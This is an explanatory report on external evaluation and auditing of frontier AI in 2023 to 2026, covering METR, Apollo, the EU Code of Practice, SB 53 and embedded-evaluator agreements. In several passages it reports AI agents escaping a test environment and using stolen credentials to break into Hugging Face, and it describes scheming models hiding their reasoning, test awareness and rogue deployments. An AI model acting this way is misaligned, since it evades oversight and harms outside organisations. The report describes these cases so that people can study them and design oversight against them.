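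METR gave three reasons. Thieves could steal the model and use it without the company's safeguards. Employees could misuse it, and the public might not know it existed. During training or internal use, the model could also pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control.

These dangers differ in how easily a company can reverse its decision. It can withdraw a public service or tell employees to stop using a model, but once it has trained the model, the weights are worth stealing even if nobody is using them. METR compared this with research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories must have strong security long before anyone turns the results into a product.

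METR therefore wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also wanted better security, monitoring of internal use and protection for whistleblowers. It still thought companies needed to test models before public release, because those tests can prevent harms such as customers using the model for cybercrime.

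An early test can tell a company how strong its security has to be, though it can't stop a theft. If the company tests only after training, it may learn what security it needs too late. The case for early testing is simpler for internal use, because the company controls when that begins. Internal use before release is now routine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card, notes that OpenAI had been using both models internally, with controls similar to those for customers. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for its ability to speed up AI research, a danger that is greatest inside an AI company.

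METR's own tests moved only partly toward earlier evaluation. In its GPT-5 report, METR also assessed whether modest further development could make the model dangerous. It called this a first step and said developers should ideally do such an evaluation before or during training. An outside tester who gets a model four weeks before release can assess the risks of the next one, but the company may already have been using the current one internally for some time.

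### Apollo's case against waiting for the final checkpoint

In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that testing the final checkpoint comes too late. It cited an incident earlier that year in which OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The behaviour arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test, so Apollo concluded that a final-checkpoint test could not have caught it.

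Apollo also repeated METR's point about internal use. It added that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) had set out a more ambitious argument in July. A scheming model escapes detection in the final checkpoint if and only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and people can't understand its reasoning well enough to see what it would do in other situations. Earlier in training, the model might be clumsier or might still write down its intentions in plain language. Testers who see only the finished model would miss this period.

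Some evidence suggests that models' tendencies change during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites research on o3, whose written reasoning mentioned being in a test 2% of the time at one stage of training and more than 20% of the time later. This supports testing more than once, but it doesn't show that scheming appears and then becomes hidden, because the tendency in this example became more visible.

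Apollo Research says it is very uncertain about that part. Nobody has yet seen such a schemer emerge in real training, so nobody knows how best to look for one. A model might also hide its goals from the start. Apollo, which plans to do this work itself, thinks the possibility is serious enough to justify building the methods now.

It proposes three levels of assessment. The simplest is to run tests on intermediate checkpoints. Second, testers could inspect the training data and the tasks that reward the model, to find out whether the company accidentally taught it to scheme. Third, they could review the company's decisions during training. For example, if staff repeatedly respond to alarming passages in a model's chain of thought by adding training examples with more pleasant reasoning, they may teach the model to hide the alarming thoughts, even though each correction looked sensible. The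 final checkpoint would then look better than a record of the corrections suggests.

### The costs of delay and repetition

Testing a final checkpoint usually delays the release for as long as the tests take. The company loses sales during the wait, and a competitor may launch first. Apollo Research calls this the biggest practical objection to testing before release. Apollo's proposal largely avoids the problem, because testers could work on intermediate checkpoints while training continues.

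Repeated testing still takes considerable work, since someone has to supply each checkpoint, run the tests and read the transcripts. Apollo suggests that testers could send a fixed set of tests for the company to run itself, which would save labour and protect secrets. But the testers couldn't adjust their tests after an odd result, and the company would know what the tests contained. Direct access to the checkpoints lets testers follow up, but it burdens both sides more. Access to training data brings further risks, since some trade secrets are short enough for a tester to remember.

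A fixed assessment period lets everyone plan, but Charnock and colleagues warn that testers may run out of time or ignore an unexpected lead that would delay the planned work. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but spent six. OpenAI agreed to the extra visits so that the investigators could clear up questions and address limitations in earlier drafts of their report.

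An open-ended assessment can let testers pursue what they find, but they and the company may disagree about when they have enough evidence. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on stopping rules and a maximum length. However long the assessment lasts, the assurance it provides starts to go out of date when the testers leave, because the company will keep changing its models, tools and monitoring.

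Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, which removes the gaps between reviews and saves testers from relearning the systems each time. It also ties up staff permanently on both sides, and testers who spend years beside a company's employees may become less independent. As a temporary alternative, they recommend regular reviews, with extra ones after major changes or incidents. A company can prepare for a review it expects. Surprise visits would help prevent this, but they are hard to arrange when testers need security checks, special laptops and staff to supervise them. Outsiders may also depend on the company to tell them about a change or an incident.

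Early external testing is easiest to justify for models that are about to gain new powers, such as permission to run experiments without supervision. A short, focused test before that permission takes effect may prevent more harm than several extra weeks of testing the finished product. When a company completes safeguards just before launch, testers can't try the final versions any earlier, so the company has to leave time in the release schedule if it wants to know whether they work.

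## From requests to standards and laws (2023–2026)

OpenAI had no obligation to let outsiders test GPT-4. In July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the White House on eight commitments, the first of which was on red-teaming.

### The White House commitments

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas including misuse, harm to society, and national security threats such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They promised a detailed programme that would draw on independent experts for every major release within scope. Testers would check whether a model makes weapons easier to build, helps hackers, can control physical equipment, can copy itself, or discriminates.

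Several of the seven requests are recognisable in this list. The companies would share best practices through a common forum, publish the results of adversarial tests, and offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses. But the list includes no promise to fix what red-teamers find. It also sets no minimum number of testers or days, so a company could arguably comply by hiring one consultant for a few hours. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press story carried by PBS, noted that some commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

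The scope was also narrow. The commitments that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that then consisted of GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others. These commitments therefore did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4, however dangerous that level of ability was.

### The executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, turned part of this into a legal duty. It defined AI red-teaming more narrowly than the 2020 report did, as structured testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system. Under this definition the developer often takes part, and the tests often run under controlled conditions.

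The order required companies developing the most powerful models to report the results of their red-team tests to the federal government. Until officials set another threshold, this applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations (individual calculations). The order also told NIST to write guidelines for the tests. It did not require companies to use outside testers, and the results went to officials, so the public would not necessarily have seen them.

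President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The companies had intended their 2023 commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, so at the federal level, red-teaming in the United States again depended on those commitments.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to do harm on a very large scale. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. The requirement that an outsider do the testing comes from the Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, not from the Act itself. CSET describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, and companies that refuse must find another way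 to show that they comply with the Act.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model for systemic risks. These risks always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

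#### When a company can go without an outsider

A company is exempt if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The new model must create no materially different danger, score no higher than the older one on quick benchmarks (apart from a negligible margin), and have no other known difference that would add to the risk. A model that advances the frontier should fail this test because its scores will be higher. The exemption is looser for other models, since a company can also compare them with a model that was on the market before the Code came out, even if no outsider ever tested the older model.

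A company is also exempt if it looked for qualified evaluators early and couldn't appoint any. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the missing evaluation in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

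This is reasonable while there are few evaluators. But the company sets the terms of the call, and if it offers little money and demands heavy confidentiality, it might well attract nobody.

#### Access, time and qualifications

Under the Code, external evaluators should receive the same kinds of resources as internal ones. These include, "as appropriate", the model's chain of thought, activations and gradients, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also receive relevant information about the training data and earlier test results, enough computing power to repeat long runs, and engineering help with bugs that would make the model look weaker than it is.

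This is close to what Apollo asked for in May 2026. But "as appropriate" can be interpreted in different ways, and the Code lets companies consider security when they decide how much access is adequate. Apollo had no access to the chain of thought when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, a year after the Code was published.

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of appropriate testing time for most risks and methods, but doesn't make this a rule. METR's four weeks with GPT-5 would just about meet that, while its week with GPT-4.5 and Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra would fall far short. Apollo's short access makes it reasonable for a regulator to ask whether OpenAI broke the Code, but it doesn't prove a breach, because another evaluator may have had longer to test for the same risk.

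External evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models, adequate information security, and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. Under the Code, signs of expertise include a relevant doctorate, three years of relevant work, or having designed a widely used evaluation. A skilled jailbreaker without credentials might qualify through equivalent experience, but a cautious company would probably prefer someone with a doctorate.

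One provision bars companies from storing or analysing an evaluator's test inputs and the model's outputs without the evaluator's permission. It addresses the problem, raised by Casper and colleagues in 2024, that a developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them.

However, the section on external evaluation does not give testers who break a safeguard the right to test the fix. It is unclear whether the section would have helped UK AISI with GPT-5.5.

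#### Who reads the results

The AI Office should receive a full report on a model by the time it goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version doesn't have to cover external evaluation, so the regulator may not learn who tested a model until three weeks after customers start using it.

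The public gets less information, because companies publish only a summary, where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive commercial details. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues wanted a trusted party to examine the private material and tell the public whether the company's claims were true. The Code mostly provides for the first part, outside access to the private material.

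### Enforcement in Brussels

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluation had 36 staff a few days before the powers took effect. That's a small team to check several of the world's richest companies, although it could commission others to help.

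The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give to external evaluators and what developers do with safety recommendations from outside (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the companies. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, then a fine.

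Outsiders have been trying to answer much the same questions from system cards and testers' blog posts. A regulator with the power to demand answers may learn more, though it has no duty to publish them.

It is less clear what the Commission can do about a model that no customer has used, since ordering a company to withdraw a product achieves little if the company never sold it. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' systems during internal tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission as saying that developers' duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

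METR and Apollo argue that some of the worst dangers arise before release, so this uncertainty affects the cases where outside testers most want earlier access. The Commission's reading fits the Code, which treats risk assessment as continuous, but it is unclear whether a court would uphold that reading if it were challenged.

By late November the Commission was still gathering information. It had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, how they had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow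 up its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Self-declaration has already failed at least once. Soares says that OpenAI did not file a report required by the Act on an incident in May.

### California and New York

California came close to requiring audits twice. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required third-party audits of developers' risk assessments and safeguards before release, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

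SB 53 covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Most of the law's duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) mentions outside testing in two places. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

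A company could apparently satisfy both provisions by stating that it uses no outside testers. But a large developer must still comply with its own framework and must not make materially false statements about it. If it promises in the framework to have outsiders test each model before release, skipping a test breaks the law, which gives a careful company a reason to promise less.

*SB 53* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an earlier draft of the bill, with amendments that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030. The draft would also have made companies disclose how long each contracted evaluator had before release, how much access it got, whether it was independent, and what limits the company placed on the assessment or on what the evaluator could say afterwards. Neither requirement is among the testing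 and disclosure duties that became law.

The loss of the disclosure rule probably matters more in the short run. The rule would have required companies to publish certain facts about every contracted evaluation. Readers now get those facts only when a tester or a company chooses to mention them.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 a "foundational but limited" regime. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law more bluntly and quotes the expert report that Newsom commissioned after the 2024 veto. That report concluded that transparency alone is insufficient and that independent verification is needed, and it cited the tobacco industry as a warning. The campaign group fears that, without verification, officials will enforce the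 law only in fairly egregious cases.

There is little public evidence yet on that point, and the state's first annual summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law's text does leave a gap, because an equally capable model built with less computing power falls outside the definition of a frontier model. A state agency must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definition.

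New York's RAISE Act ended up similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, where California usually allows 15 days. The agreed penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act doesn't require companies to hire outside testers, and it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

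The documents differ a good deal in what they demand of outside testing:

| Document | Outside testing | Force in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Promised, with no minimum | Voluntary |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Not required, though companies had to report red-team results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Required of signatories, with two exemptions | A voluntary way of meeting legal duties; the Commission is gathering information |
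| SB 53, 2025 | Companies disclose whether and how they use it | In force |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | Not required | Not yet in force |

### *Frontier AI Auditing*

The 2020 report recommended only a task force to study auditing. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing*. In a frontier AI audit, as they define it, an outside party rigorously checks whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and assesses how well the company's systems and conduct meet the standards that apply to them. Auditors must have deep, secure access to non-public information, which excludes most of what people call external red-teaming, including good work by people who can access only the finished chatbot.

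Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that difference clear.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best current practice |
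| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Whether risks across the company are under control, with moderate confidence | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of systems and processes | The same, with much greater confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can detect attempts to mislead the audit | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

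METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max illustrates the lowest level, since it relied on OpenAI's statement that the company had not trained the model to hide its reasoning. An auditor at AAL-2 would want to see training records or question the staff involved. An auditor at AAL-4 would also have to confirm that nobody had altered the records, which nobody currently knows how to do for a company of this size.

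Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, as the baseline for all frontier AI. This is more demanding than "level one" suggests, because every frontier developer would have to match the best outside assessments that any developer had allowed by January 2026.

#### Independence

The 2020 report said that auditors should have strong incentives to be truthful, but gave few details. Under the 2026 framework, auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period.

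That last rule would be difficult for such a small field. Barnes and Brundage both came from OpenAI. People who have built frontier models often know where to look for problems, so a long cooling-off period would exclude some of the best auditors along with the most compromised.

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives, which goes further than the 2020 report did, but the problem remains unsolved.

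#### What changed after 2020

Some of the 2026 requests have no counterpart in the 2020 report. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models that only employees use. An audit's conclusions would expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, with continuous monitoring between deeper reviews. They also want a formal accreditation scheme and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. They suggest that governments make audits a condition of buying AI for high-stakes uses such as defence and health care.

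The 2020 report said only that auditors' results might be made public. The new framework sets out a standard report, with an unredacted version for the company's board and in some cases for regulators, and a summarised or redacted one for everyone else. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce are among the 2026 authors, and their organisations would probably get some of the work. As in 2020, most authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

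### The case against making audits compulsory

The most obvious objection to audits is their cost. The developer has to pay the auditor and set aside engineers' time and computing power, and the audit may delay a launch. This is a serious problem for a start-up but a fairly weak complaint from a company with billions in revenue. Even a $5 million audit would cost a developer above SB 53's revenue threshold at most 1% of its annual revenue. The Code lets smaller companies ask the AI Office for support.

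The shortage of auditors is a harder objection to answer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection chose 2030 for its proposed audits because the industry of AI auditors was "nascent" and needed time to grow. If every large developer had to buy an audit next year, people who had never done one would carry out many of them. But auditors have little reason to hire and train staff for a market that may never exist. A distant deadline deals with both problems reasonably well, so it is a pity that California abandoned the requirement instead of keeping it with the delay.

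Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". A legislature that had fixed the required tests in 2023 would probably have left out test awareness, which by 2026 had made some of Apollo's results nearly impossible to interpret. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and measures, and an auditor of auditors, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American listed companies, to check the quality of the work. The Code instead requires "state-of-the-art" methods, which can change without a new law but leaves companies a lot of room to decide what the phrase means.

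Each additional person with access to a model increases the risk of leaks, and attackers have already targeted METR. The Code therefore lets companies run background checks on people who may get access to unreleased weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of the audit team, on site and under strict confidentiality, or having an AI system summarise information that auditors can't see directly. Using an AI system this way is less convincing when the audit is partly about whether the company's AI can be trusted.

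A broader objection is that nobody has enough evidence to know which rules would help. Newsom made a similar argument in his 2024 veto, asking for regulation informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. Outside testing is one of the main ways to get such evidence, so the lack of it is a much better reason to be cautious about banning models than to leave them untested. None of these objections applies strongly to the disclosure rule that California dropped, since a company already knows how many days it gave an evaluator and what it forbade the evaluator to publish.

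## Evaluators inside the companies and the dispute over their independence (2026)

In 2026 outside evaluators began to see companies' private records, and by the autumn some were working in the companies' offices. They learned far more than they could have through an interface. They also came to rely on the companies for nearly everything they saw, so people who had argued about access now argued about the evaluators' independence too.

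### METR's pilot with four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, concerns the danger of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have made it highly robust against security measures. It expected them to get substantially better at this within months.

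METR assessed companies rather than individual models, and designed the exercise so that it could be repeated regularly, regardless of release dates. It wrote a private report for each company, which then decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. No company had the right to approve the public report as a whole. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made some minor edits after they commented.

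METR was open about the weak points of this arrangement. Any company could have left before approving the use of its information, without the public knowing. All four stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. An evaluator also has a reason to be lenient with a company that can quietly leave.

METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting details were left out without a note. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This probably made it easier for four competitors to take part, but a regulator would have wanted to know which of them had the worst controls.

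A reader commented on METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This seems true of any voluntary scheme. METR had already acknowledged that its need for good relationships affected the design, including the silent exit. It stood by its conclusions and wanted clearer rules next time on what companies must disclose.

METR had less editorial freedom in its next evaluation. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) defended working this way for now, saying it let both sides try out methods "without the additional friction of a formalized oversight relationship".

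### The September pledge

In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers to find information they needed for a task (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Models from Anthropic and Google had also got into other organisations' systems during internal tests. According to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

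In his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same and give the evaluators employee-level access. By 18 September Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had also publicly supported the idea.

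Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators who would do much more than test models. They would watch models develop during training, track decisions about how to build and use them, and talk directly to employees. They could also report incidents to the public and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could plausibly satisfy that wording with an ordinary testing contract, so it is a much weaker promise than employee-level access. The difference mattered in November, when OpenAI presented its own agreements as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

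### Five conditions

More than 100 people signed an open letter on 18 September about what would make embedded evaluation credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among them, as well as Miles Brundage and Stephen Casper, lead authors of earlier proposals on auditing. They set five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
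2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publicly explain where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company can ask for redactions only to protect critical interests, such as security or intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
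4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

The third and fifth conditions conflict in practice. A company that shows an evaluator everything a senior employee sees will want more control over what the evaluator publishes. To address this, the signatories limited the reasons for redaction, but they did not specify who would decide whether those reasons apply to a particular passage.

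The letter cites a standard called AEF-1 as one example of suitable terms and lists work by METR, SecureBio and Transluce as early uses of it. The METR work listed is the *Frontier Risk Report*, which had silent exits and some unmarked redactions. An evaluation under AEF-1 therefore does not necessarily meet all five conditions.

Some of the signatories work for organisations that stood to gain from the letter, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, though everyone signed in a personal capacity. Besides their own access, they asked companies to be more open with the public and to give other researchers broader access, and they warned against treating embedded evaluators as a replacement for either.

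### What the contracts allow

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work with employee-like access. They received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions, which it promised to keep narrow. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company would not be able to silence METR.

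METR did some of its work that autumn under older terms. Five days after the announcement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had held a veto over their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything. The reviewers had started before the new arrangement and saw only Anthropic's internal risk report. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

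OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It offered them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and can publish, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Apollo's agreement has the most detailed public terms. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one on what training rewarded and one on evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect misbehaviour. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.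 If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The table compares the main arrangements. A dash means that the terms are unclear.

| Arrangement in 2026 | What the evaluator could examine | The company's control over the text | What the evaluator could disclose about that control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR with four companies, May | Internal models and non-public information about their use | Each could redact its own information, but none could block the report | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant |
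| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model and OpenAI's answers to questions | OpenAI had to approve the text | OpenAI's legal right to block some conclusions |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, October | The internal risk report | Veto and redaction | That Anthropic redacted nothing |
| METR on Anthropic, November | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Whether it did, and whether findings depended on it |
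| Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November | Selected models, checkpoints, records and staff | OpenAI can request redactions and must attest to some staff statements | How redactions and refusals affect the conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI, announced in November | Checkpoints and records from one large training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | — |

Mowshowitz thought people should be happy that OpenAI was voluntarily doing this with credible partners. He also argued that it fell short of Altman's promise, and reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He is right about the promise, because an employee on OpenAI's safety team could normally follow a lead from one training run to another, while METR's first assessment is limited to a single run. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, so it may still widen them.

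Anthropic's terms come closer to its pledge, at least for METR. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners, government officials who work inside the banks they supervise, is less convincing. METR works inside the company but has none of an examiner's legal powers. A bank can't choose its examiners or negotiate what they may report.

### Money and other business

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens (credits for running them). METR used the tokens Anthropic supplied for the November assessment mostly to analyse data. Donors cover METR's other costs. They committed roughly $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026, so METR could survive a dispute with any one company.

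Money is probably the smallest concern about METR's independence. The tokens have some value, and an evaluator without them might have to run fewer tests, but a company that wanted to punish METR would do more damage by refusing to let it in.

Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who depend on it financially or operationally. The METR team inside Anthropic arguably depends on it operationally by design, because it uses the company's equipment, offices and internal tools. METR (2026) described the attacks on its own systems in March and May as near-misses, and keeping Anthropic's secrets on Anthropic's machines reduces the risk that such an attack would expose them. But it also leaves the company running the systems its evaluators use to investigate it.

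Anthropic announced its partnership with the consultancy Accenture the same day the evaluators published their letter. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's share would be about 14 times the commitments METR had just raised. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead work that includes red-teaming models and testing safeguards.

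Accenture's main business is helping companies and governments use AI. Anthropic presents this as an advantage because Accenture knows how organisations use AI in practice. But a consultancy that earns money when clients adopt AI has some reason to want leading models to look safe. The letter's first condition bars evaluators from having other significant business with the company they assess, which firms like Accenture will find hardest to meet. A donor-funded nonprofit has fewer conflicts of interest, but it would struggle to supply enough people for every developer. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund this work.

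Goodfire, which studies the internals of models, raises a different problem. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. Under the November agreement, Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful to OpenAI, but the other three are better suited to checking OpenAI's claims for the public.

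### A small field

Many evaluators know the people they evaluate. METR's Beth Barnes, who once worked at OpenAI, co-wrote the October review of Anthropic. METR began as part of ARC, and the funder Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives at the time, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of Dario Amodei. People were already questioning METR's independence on these grounds when it split from ARC.

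None of this shows that a friendship changed a finding, and METR has criticised Anthropic in public several times. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risks from automated AI research were low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its employees. METR objected to the survey's sample size, question framing and coarse answers, and cited its own research on how poorly people judge such things.

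The October review was also critical. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July. But it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought less of one of the company's safeguards than they would have from the public evidence alone.

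Both reviews are critical, but they are imperfect evidence of independence because outsiders see only the criticism that evaluators chose to publish. METR left some unflattering claims out of the four-company report, but a completely independent evaluator would also leave out weakly supported ones, so it is difficult to tell how much METR's relationship with the companies affected what it omitted.

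Working side by side for months may make this worse, because it is harder to write that a team's argument is poor after having lunch with them every day. But an evaluator who understands why people made a decision is less likely to publish a criticism that misses the point. Using several evaluators, as the letter recommends, would help if they do not all come from the same few organisations.

### Who chooses the questions

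An evaluator that is completely free to publish can still miss the main problem if the company chooses what to examine. OpenAI's agreement with METR covers the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can design experiments and search for failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed. But it can't include a smaller run in the assessment, even if the problem started there.

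The largest run is a sensible one to inspect when staff are limited, and an independent evaluator might well have chosen it too. The agreement is less satisfactory as a precedent, because a company that knows in advance which run outsiders will inspect can take more care with that run.

Apollo has four claims to assess:

- OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
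- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

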